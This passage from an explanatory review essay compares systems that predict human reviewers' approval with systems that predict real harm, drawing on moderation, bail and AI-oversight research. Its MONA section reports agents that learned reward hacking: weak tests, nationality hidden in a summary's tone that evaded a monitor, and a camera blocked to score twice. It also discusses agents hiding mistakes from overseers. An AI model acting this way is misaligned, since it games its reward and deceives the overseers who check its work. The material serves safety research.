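The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. If a "harmful" label from either annotator had been enough, 20 of the 60 responses (33.3%) would have counted as harmful. At least 12 responses were therefore harmful only in the other annotator's opinion, and following that annotator instead would have produced a largely different list of misses.

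This changes the meaning of the earlier result that other judges caught at most one of ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Those ten are all the confidently passed responses in the audit with a final label of "harmful". GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. Some of the strongest judges available may share a blind spot, or they may have applied a standard that some people share, since at least one of the two annotators did not label each response harmful. General leniency does not explain the strong judges' misses. Among responses that Jev was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful ones, while also flagging about a quarter of the harmless ones.

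The 30 confident misses in the offline test are separate because they rest on that dataset's own human labels, which the audit did not recheck. "Disputed" describes the ten cases in the audit more accurately than "error". Calling one of them an error requires a standard that doesn't depend on which annotator had the final say, such as a written rule on how much medical detail is too much, or evidence of what people could do with the answer. Saunders and colleagues didn't have this difficulty, because nobody could dispute whether Road Runner had died in the game.

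## What does content moderation show about reviewers' labels and real harm?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which users' posts a website should remove. It raises the same difficulty as the disputed chatbot responses, since nobody can call a decision wrong without a standard to judge it by. But researchers have often asked many people to label the same post, which makes it easier to see what a label depends on.

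A moderation system can predict at least four things: whether a post contains something the written policy prohibits, whether a moderator would remove it, whether readers find it offensive, and whether it leads to harm. Suppose a neighbourhood forum bans swearing and insults. In one post, someone calls a friend a magnificent bastard to thank him for repairing the shared boiler. In another, someone politely mentions which bakery a woman works at and on which evenings she locks up alone, and her violent former partner reads the forum.

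| | Thanks for the boiler | Post about the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Has a feature the policy prohibits | Yes | No |
| A moderator would remove it | Probably not | Only if the moderator knows about the former partner |
| Readers find it offensive | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| Leads to harm | No | Possibly very serious harm |

A system that applies the policy literally removes the harmless post, while one that predicts how moderators or readers would judge it leaves it up. None of these systems is likely to remove the dangerous post.

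### Asking about facts and asking for a verdict

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the first two predictions coincide when a rule is simple. If a school bans meals high in sugar, for example, it might be enough to ask people which meals are high in sugar and let a computer apply the rule. The study used four invented rules, covering clothes for an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings, and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features.

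The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each rule and recruited participants online. One group answered only factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. They counted an item as a violation if the participant reported any of the three features. Another group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified the verdict. Twenty people in each group labeled each item.

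Answers to the factual questions implied more violations under all four rules. On average, the share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothes and comments. The two groups' labels differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the labels differed significantly on 63.3%.

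Part of this difference could come from errors accumulating across features. If people wrongly report each of three features 5% of the time, independently, they will wrongly trigger a rule that requires only one of them 14% of the time. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they judged only facts. Missing context doesn't explain the difference either. A third group's answers still differed from the verdicts after the researchers explained the purpose of the factual questions, such as judging clothes for an office or school. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the verdict before or after the facts.

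Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. The expected-loss calculation from Turan's example shows how this could work. If a wrongful accusation is as bad as an overlooked violation, it makes sense to call a post a violation once it is more than 50% likely to break the rule. If a wrongful accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%, and many borderline posts no longer count as violations, even though reviewers' views of the facts haven't changed.

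The difference also appeared in models trained on the labels. Models trained on factual answers predicted people's verdicts less accurately and wrongly called more items violations. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On the forum comments, asking for verdicts instead of facts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

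Here the gap is an excess of rejections, whereas most of the errors in earlier sections were dangerous approvals. The excess is relative to what the participants wanted, and the researchers treat the participants' verdicts as correct because they aim to automate human judgment. The harsher model could still be the better predictor of harm, because for a child who shouldn't eat much sugar, the sugar in the meal matters more than whether an adult feels comfortable calling it a violation. The rules were also invented, and no participant's verdict affected a real person.

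The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which suggests some caution about using labels from one setting in another. In Turan's example, where a missed catastrophe was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was about 2%, far below the 50% or more that suits accusations against people. A safety gate trained on the verdicts of reviewers who hate to accuse anyone unfairly would therefore be too lenient, even if those reviewers understood the facts perfectly.

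### How labels depend on the labeler

Readers differ in what they find offensive. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. One factor in the disagreement was whether they had experienced harassment themselves.

Disagreement does more damage when it follows a pattern, because a classifier can learn the pattern. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that crowdworkers who labeled two widely used collections of tweets were more likely to label a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" if it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Some ordinary phrases in this dialect contain words that outsiders take as insults. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored "I saw him yesterday"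 at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%.

The researchers trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly applied the label to tweets that the crowdworkers had not labeled that way.

| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

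In the first collection, the classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others, so overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Most tweets in this collection were labeled offensive, so a classifier that calls nearly everything offensive can look accurate. The error rates in the table are calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct. If the crowdworkers labeled some harmless tweets offensive because of the tweets' dialect, the true rates of wrongful flagging are higher.

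Telling labelers more about a tweet changed their answers. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, labelers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of those in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told labelers the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked labelers to consider the tweet author's likely race. The extra information may have corrected a misunderstanding, though Sap and colleagues note that some labelers may just have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced.

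Labelers' ratings also vary with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while people who thought hate speech did more harm rated them as more racist (0.53). More conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more toxic. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found associations in the same direction for anti-Black posts.

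Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs more closely than other people's ratings. A team that used the tool would have adopted that standard without choosing it. Black and white participants' ratings were fairly close, though. Both groups considered the anti-Black posts highly offensive, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, respectively.

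### When a perfect prediction of the majority isn't enough

When reviewers disagree, developers often use the majority's label. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculates how well a classifier that perfectly predicts the majority's label would perform if each person judged its decisions by their own opinion.

Measuring real disagreement among annotators first requires separating it from slips. Some annotators labeled the same comment twice and didn't always give the same answer. If p is the chance that a person's label differs from their usual answer, two labels from that person differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, the two labels differed 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18.

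Now take a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic. If s is the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic", then

0.6 = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p,

which gives s ≈ 0.65. A classifier that calls this comment toxic therefore contradicts the settled opinion of about 35% of people, and one that doesn't contradicts 65%. No single verdict can satisfy everyone.

On Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments, a perfect predictor of the combined label had an AUROC of 0.73 when measured against individual opinions, where guessing would score 0.5. A more optimistic method of estimating reviewers' slips raised this to 0.81. A real classifier scored 0.97 against the combined labels but 0.73 against individual opinions. That is about the same as the perfect predictor, so further training on majority labels could hardly have improved the classifier by this measure.

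The perfect predictor's recall was 0.49, which means that when a person's settled judgment was that a comment was toxic, the combined label was non-toxic about half the time.

The adjustment mattered much less where people mostly agree. By the same method, a perfect predictor of the majority was still right 99.7% of the time about which meaning of a word a sentence used and 91.1% of the time about what a small image showed, but 62.6% of the time about the credibility of articles. Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which the moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

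One response is to choose openly whose opinion counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts how each annotator would label a new comment. A developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain mix of backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description, predicts their labels, and combines the labels into a verdict.

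The choice of annotators can decide whether a comment is allowed. Suppose a comment targets a group that makes up 10% of annotators. If 80% of that group and 30% of everyone else consider the comment toxic, only 35% of all annotators do, and a majority vote allows it. If a jury of annotators gives the group half the seats, the expected share is 55%, and the jury would usually reject the comment.

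When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for toxic comments, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as an existing dataset did. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model that predicted individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. These results show that the choice of labelers affects which comments are classified as toxic, but they don't show that the changed classifications prevented more harm.

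Jury learning still predicts approval, even when the jurors are chosen deliberately. Members of a targeted group may recognize a threat that others miss, so giving them more seats could make the verdicts better reflect the consequences. But changing the jurors doesn't help with the post about the bakery unless one of them knows about the former partner.

### Predicting what moderators would remove

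Two communities that both ask members to "be civil" may remove quite different comments. According to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), written rules rarely capture the criteria moderators use, which also depend on the topic and on what members expect. The paper therefore trains a separate model on each community's moderation decisions to recover its criteria. Some norms do apply widely. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied violations of both widely shared and local norms on Reddit, at several scales.

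*Crossmod* (2019) describes a system that uses such common ground to recommend comments for removal. It combines many classifiers trained on moderators' past decisions in different Reddit communities. Its designers tested it on simulated live conversations from two communities with more than ten million subscribers each, and asked four moderators to review a sample of the comments. The system was 86% accurate at identifying what moderators would remove and caught more than 87.5% of those comments.

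The moderators also agreed with 95.3% of its recommendations to remove a comment, yet 98.3% of these comments were still online. Moderators may never have seen them, or the four reviewers may have been stricter in the study than moderators are in their daily work. Either way, the decisions moderators would make after reading the comments are very different from those in the website's records.

A classifier trained on moderation records can mistake comments that moderators never saw for comments they approved. Suppose moderators would remove all 1,000 abusive comments if they saw them, but they see only 50. The records then contain 50 removals and 950 comments left online. A classifier that treats "left online" as "approved" learns that such comments have a 95% chance of approval. This makes the moderators look extremely lenient, even though they approved none of the comments.

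Records of AI agents' actions can contain the same mistake. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have let some shell commands run automatically, so people may not have read every action they didn't stop. Actions that nobody read need a separate label, such as "not reviewed".

*MoMoE* (2025) proposes combining AI "moderation experts" for use across communities. It argues that such systems should support human moderators instead of replacing them, and should give reasons that moderators can check. That could help with local norms and missing context, but moderators have to be able to check the reasons in practice. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, better arguments led evaluators to accept more wrong answers.

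### Forecasting an attack before it happens

Crossmod judges comments that people have already written. A forecaster tries to predict a later event, which brings it closer to a harm predictor.

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) looked for early signs that a polite discussion between Wikipedia editors would end in a personal attack. It paired 635 conversations that ended in an attack with 635 from the same discussion pages that stayed civil. The task was to read only the first comment and first reply of each conversation and pick the one in each pair that later turned hostile.

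Blunt questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common before an attack. Greetings, thanks and cautious phrases such as "I think" were more common in conversations that stayed civil. A simple classifier using such features was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding Perspective's toxicity scores raised its accuracy to 64.9%. The majority vote of three human volunteers was right 72% of the time.

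Later systems read the whole conversation and update their forecast after each comment. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on this version of the task, again with equal numbers of hostile and civil conversations. The best was right 71.0% of the time on Reddit and 69.2% on Wikipedia. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, so current leading models may do better.

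Crossmod is given the offending comment, while the forecasters have to predict one that hasn't been written yet, so the difference between Crossmod's 86% and these figures doesn't show that Crossmod is the better tool. Even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong, because what happens next may depend on someone's mood or on whether a third person joins in.

False alarms become a serious problem when attacks are rare. On Reddit, the best model warned about 76.1% of the conversations that turned hostile and 34.2% of those that didn't. If one conversation in 100 turned hostile, then among 10,000 conversations the model would warn correctly about 76 and needlessly about 3,386, so about one warning in 46 would be right.

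General language models can predict hostility even more readily. In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted hostility in 73.6% of conversations, although only half turned hostile and the examples it was given were evenly balanced.

People seem better than models at recognizing when a tense exchange will calm down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and raised an alarm if they expected an attack. In the second round, they were about as accurate overall as the best model. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model, but they missed more of the attacks.

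The model's estimate of risk averaged 61% when the volunteers raised an alarm and 72% when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply waiting for stronger signs of trouble. The estimated risk fell with the next comment after 61% of the model's alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers'. The model was trained on conversations cut off just before the final comment, so it may have learned to recognize present tension more than where a conversation is heading.

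Kim and colleagues then added a second step to the model. When the risk is high, the system simulates possible replies and waits for another comment if a recovery looks plausible. This substantially reduced false alarms without lowering overall accuracy. Waiting in a conversation usually risks only one more unpleasant comment, but a gate that waits to see whether an agent will undo a deletion needs a snapshot to restore if the agent doesn't.

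Strictly speaking, even these forecasters predict reviewers' judgments rather than harm. In the Reddit data, a conversation counts as hostile if a moderator removed its last comment for rudeness, so the "consequence" is itself a moderator's verdict. For Wikipedia, Perspective first picked out likely attacks, and three crowdworkers then had to agree on each one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss subtler attacks. A forecaster trained on such data learns to predict what those reviewers will later recognize as an attack, and nothing in its training would lead it to flag the post about the bakery.

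### Would removing the post prevent the harm?

Even a correct forecast of harm doesn't show whether a moderator's warning would help. Suppose a moderator has time to post a warning in only one of two conversations. The first has a 70% chance of ending in an attack, which a warning would reduce to 65%. The second has a 30% chance, which a warning would reduce to 10%. A forecaster would rank the first conversation as riskier, but a warning in the second would prevent four times as many attacks on average.

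What the moderator needs to know is the difference

P(harm | leave it alone) − P(harm | step in).

None of the labeling and forecasting studies described here compared what happened to readers with and without removals. Crossmod's reviewers only said what they would remove. Zhang and colleagues point out that their results are correlations, and that finding the causes of hostility would take randomized experiments. Such an experiment could hide toxic posts from a random half of a website's users and compare the two halves.

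An experiment also has to measure an outcome other than the label that triggered the removal. If a classifier removes toxic posts and the same classifier then counts how many are left, the count will fall even if nobody is better off. Measuring how many people stop using the forum or are attacked offline would give better evidence. These events are rarer and have many other causes, so the experiment would need many more people to detect an effect.

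Wrongful removals should also count as harm. When Anthropic's classifier needlessly blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, but a person whose harmless post is removed because of its dialect loses the chance to speak and may not try again. A rate of needless blocks that is acceptable for an AI agent could therefore be far too high for moderating people's posts.

In another respect, overseeing agents is easier than moderating content. A developer can often run the same command in a copy of a project and see which files it destroys, but a moderator has no similar way to test who would read the post about the bakery.

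## Should a system predict approval, consequences or both?

Bail hearings allow an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of predictor, because researchers could train both on the same cases. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The judge therefore has to predict a consequence, and court records later show whether each released defendant appeared.

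Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained one model to predict approval, meaning which defendants judges would jail, and another to predict harm, meaning which defendants would miss a court date. The approval model's training data did not include what defendants did after release.

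### A model of the judges beat the judges

Work schedules largely determine which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues took the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released and compared ways of choosing which of them to jail. They knew how all these people had behaved after release, so they could check every choice. The table compares the next most lenient fifth of judges with the model of the judges, which chose people to jail in order of how likely judges were to jail them. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court.

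| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Rise in detention (percentage points) | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Model of the judges, with the same rise in detention | 6.6 | 13.4% |
| Model of the judges, with the same fall in crime | 4.7 | 9.9% |

Jailing people in order of their predicted risk worked even better. The model that had only learned to imitate the judges achieved roughly half of that gain.

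To see how an imitation can beat the original, write a judge's estimate of a defendant's risk as

h = t(x) + b(x) + e.

Here t(x) is the true risk of defendants with record x, b(x) is the error that judges share about such defendants, and e is everything else that affects the judge's estimate, such as mood or the defendant's appearance. A model trained on many decisions averages out e and predicts t(x) + b(x). If e is unrelated to how the defendant later behaves, the average squared error falls from b² + Var(e) to b².

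Suppose the true risk is 30% and judges' estimates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 18 points for a single judge and 10 for a model that predicts the judges' average. Only a model trained on outcomes can remove the remaining 10 points.

The judges' shared errors were most visible among the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. Judges usually jailed some kinds of high-risk defendant but treated other, similarly risky kinds as safe. A model that predicted the judges' decisions would keep releasing those defendants.

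The model learned from many judges, so its advantage might have come from pooling their opinions. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models still outperformed the actual judges. The model of the judges also did better than the judges in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants.

Psychologists had found the same effect decades earlier. Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that simple formulas fitted to clinicians' diagnoses were usually more accurate than the clinicians. Robyn Dawes called the technique "judgmental bootstrapping" in 1971.

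Imitating reviewers works only if e is mostly noise. In the office_tmp example, e included useful information because a few reviewers opened the folder, so a gate that imitated them from the request alone did worse than they did. Imitation also can't fix a blind spot like the one about the cleanup script, where there is little random error to average out.

### Agents that aim for approval

The case for predicting approval is stronger when a system chooses its own actions. An agent that looks for the action with the best outcome, by some definition, may find one that fits the definition but that nobody wanted. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative. They try to predict how an overseer would rate an action after thinking about it at length.

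Christiano argues that approval-directed agents fail more gently than goal-directed ones. If the overseer is bored and rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, which someone will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because people who found it would stop the agent from reaching that goal. An approval-directed agent would hide a mistake only if it expected the overseer to rate hiding it highly.

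The drawback of predicting approval is that the agent's decisions can be only as good as the overseer's judgment. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer gives the best action 1 point and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 points for driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating of driving across drops to about −9. Most approval records contain only a yes or a no, so a model trained on them can't learn how bad each mistake would be.

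A more basic objection is that people want good consequences, and approval is only a proxy for them. Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, which defends approval-directed agents, acknowledges that the two are most likely to diverge at the extremes. The action with the highest predicted rating may be the one the overseer is most likely to misunderstand, or the one with the most manipulative argument in its favour.

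The essay replies that rating individual actions leaves less room for such surprises than rating outcomes. It also suggests that other AI systems of similar ability could help the overseer, for example by arguing for alternative actions. Later experiments have weakened both replies. Wen and colleagues trained models whose individual answers misled people, and the studies of correlated errors suggest that an AI assistant may share the blind spot it is supposed to point out.

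### How MONA limits planning

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a related idea into a training method called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s with the highest value of

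r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It has nothing to gain in training from a step that sets up a trick for later.

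The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but very simple tests, which a bad program can pass | Write better tests and programs that solve more of the real problem |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decide without using nationality |
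| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with a box and score twice | Push in one box |

In the loan task, the right decision in the data matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the agent could score higher by using nationality. A second model, the monitor, penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent learned to describe a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt. The monitor gave almost no penalties, but when the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the agent's score dropped sharply. A monitor that predicts what an overseer would object to can therefore miss a code that two steps of the same agent share.

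In the programming task, MONA earned a lower reward in training than the ordinary method, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the agent hadn't written. A developer who compared only the rewards would have chosen the worse model.

The overseer's forecasts didn't have to be perfect. In the box task, the researchers added random errors to them and could still find settings that produced good behaviour. But random errors are easier to handle than consistent ones, and the experiment didn't test an overseer who always misjudges the same step.

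Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of a model finish each application. They then rated the agent's summary by the quality of that model's decision. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because this helped the other model earn a higher score. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the plan achieves.

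MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as a flattering answer or a program that lists the expected test results. The agent still has a reason to make the current step look better than it is. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could usually detect and fix.

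The original MONA box task used approval computed from a policy already known to be good. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with a learned approval predictor. The best run never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have learned enough to do anything useful or harmful. It is still unknown whether learned approval keeps MONA's benefits after full training.

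### Predicted permission is not permission

Permission sometimes matters in itself, and even an accurate prediction of approval can't fully replace it. Even if a system is 99% sure that a woman would agree to share her medical records, she hasn't agreed. Predicting permission can help a system decide when to ask and how to interpret what a person has already said. If the decision belongs to that person and the stakes are high, the system should ask.

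### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

*RLHS* describes the opposite remedy to MONA's, because it shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge. Foresight value depends on what the person believes after talking to the chatbot, whereas hindsight value is the average benefit under a separate model's predictions of what will happen. The chatbot can influence the person's beliefs, but leaving the conversation out of the separate model's prompt keeps the chatbot from influencing that model's predictions.

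Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer has a 20% chance of having it. Buying it is worth 1 point if it does and −1 if it doesn't. An honest chatbot leaves the shopper believing the chance is 20%, so the purchase has a foresight value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A boastful chatbot raises the shopper's belief to 90% and the foresight value to 0.8. The hindsight value is −0.6 with either chatbot, so training on it doesn't reward boasting.

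Even a wrong simulation removes the reason to mislead people, but it can still teach bad advice. If it puts the chance at 40%, the hindsight value is −0.2 with either chatbot, so training doesn't reward boasting. If it puts the chance at 60%, the value becomes 0.2, and training favours recommending a television that will probably disappoint.

In the experiments, a chatbot answered questions about three products whose features only it could see. A larger language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the rating. The researchers scored a purchase as −1 if it didn't meet the shopper's requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. The table shows results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

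| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rating after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The weaker simulator worsened the results only slightly here, perhaps because it is easy to predict whether a television will meet a stated requirement. In the study with 200 real participants, the true benefit was −0.16 with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with one trained on hindsight.

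The number of steps the simulation covers also matters. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before it, and rewards differ by at most one point, the benefit that an N-step simulation leaves out can change a comparison by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation of a few steps would miss damage that appears months later, such as data lost because a backup was missing.

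Farquhar and colleagues cite *RLHS* and argue that foresight feedback will be safer than hindsight feedback for future superhuman systems. The two sets of experiments don't really conflict, because the agents had different ways to influence the outcome. The shopping chatbot couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution. The loan agent could steer the model that finished its work, and the score rewarded basing decisions on nationality, which the designers had forbidden. Hindsight helps when the agent can't tamper with the outcome and the outcome measures what people want.

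Training on outcomes could also reward well-meant lies. Kazeev and Phan, who recommend judging AI by outcomes, point out that exaggerating how well a treatment works may get patients to stick to it. They therefore rule out dishonesty even when it would produce a good result.

### A blocked action never shows its harm

In the *RLHS* human study, people who bought nothing never learned whether a product would have met their needs, so a chatbot would never have been corrected for talking someone out of a good purchase.

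This is the problem of selective labels, where the data include outcomes only for the cases a decision-maker allowed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) represents each case with a true outcome Y* and a decision D. The data include Y* if D = 1, as when a bank grants a loan, and a blank if D = 0. A model trained on these data therefore learns P(harm | x, allowed) instead of P(harm | x).

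A model that learns about harm only from the outcomes of approved requests can badly underestimate it. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests to delete a database. In 900, the database is in use and deleting it would be a disaster, while the other 100 concern test copies that nobody needs. Reviewers know which is which and approve only the 100 test-copy deletions, none of which does any harm. If the model can't see what the reviewers saw, it estimates a 0% chance of harm for a request that is dangerous 90% of the time. The better the reviewers are at blocking harmful requests, the more misleading the outcome data become. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes the same problem with judges who know more than the records show.

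If reviewers reject every request of a certain kind, the data contain no outcomes for that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the model must extrapolate from other cases, which may be quite different.

Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. In a lending version of the paper's example, every applicant would repay. One in ten is type A and the rest are type B. The lender's model has one adjustable number θ, say between 0 and 3, and gives type A a probability σ(θ) of repaying and type B σ(−θ). The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

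If θ starts even slightly above 0, only type A gets loans. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to 3, where type B has an estimated 5% chance of repaying. The lender never finds out that this estimate is wrong. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have set θ to 0, and everyone would have received a loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest setting a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and training a model against the least favourable value in that range. If the ranges are narrow or the lender rejects few people, the model stays close to the one that complete data would have produced. In their lending simulations, this method worked nearly as well as training on all the outcomes.

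Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison by letting the model jail only people whom lenient judges had released. They also estimated that a model making all the decisions, including releasing people whom judges had jailed, could have cut crime by 24.7% without jailing more people. This estimate is less certain, because they had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants who were released. The conclusion still held when they assumed fairly extreme differences between the two groups.

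For AI agents, trial runs like Caper's can show what a blocked file operation would have done, but they can't show what an unsent email would have led to.

### Rare, late and incomplete outcomes

Serious harms are usually rare. If one action in 10,000 does serious damage, a developer needs the outcomes of about a million actions to collect 100 examples.

Outcomes can also take years to observe. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child-abuse hotline decide which calls a social worker should investigate. The county uses a model that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examined data in which each label covered the 730 days after the call.

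The county's example also shows that an outcome can leave out what matters. Many children at risk can stay at home if their family gets help, so a model that predicts only removals may give them a low score. The visit itself may also prevent harm, so a call that needed an investigation can be labeled as if it didn't. Similarly, if an engineer notices an agent's mistake and repairs it within minutes, the records may show no damage.

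Poor measures of outcomes can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a health-care model that used patients' costs to measure their needs. Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the model could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

Judges might care about more than missed court dates, so Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes. They found that following the model's ranking would have reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. Requiring that the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail not rise would have removed almost none of the benefit. They couldn't check whether judges also considered defendants' jobs or families, because the data didn't include that information.

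### Learning from experts where they agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues combine both kinds of label, using experts' decisions where the experts agree and observed outcomes everywhere else. Usually only one person has judged each case, so the method has to estimate whether experts would agree.

They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it is at least 95% sure of the answer. Then they estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more. If a prediction depends on one or two people, they don't count it as agreement. The remaining cases form a set 𝒜, and the training label becomes

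the expert's decision, if the case is in 𝒜;
the observed outcome, if it isn't.

This can also fill some of the gaps that selective labels leave. When experts always screen out a certain kind of call, there are no outcomes to learn from, but their consistent decision can be used as a label.

The researchers tested the method on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts. The observed outcome was whether a patient was admitted to hospital, but patients over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority. The table gives the AUROC for identifying all patients who needed priority.

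| How the simulated experts erred | Outcomes only | Experts' decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed about one group of patients, accurate about the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turned away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All of them turned away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

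The combined labels worked best until every expert made the same mistake every time. An 80% bias did little damage because the experts' decisions weren't predictable enough to count as agreement, so the method used the outcomes instead. When the bias was total, the method treated it as agreement and replaced the correct labels with the experts' mistakes. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar jump in damage when a faulty verifier's mistakes became fully consistent.

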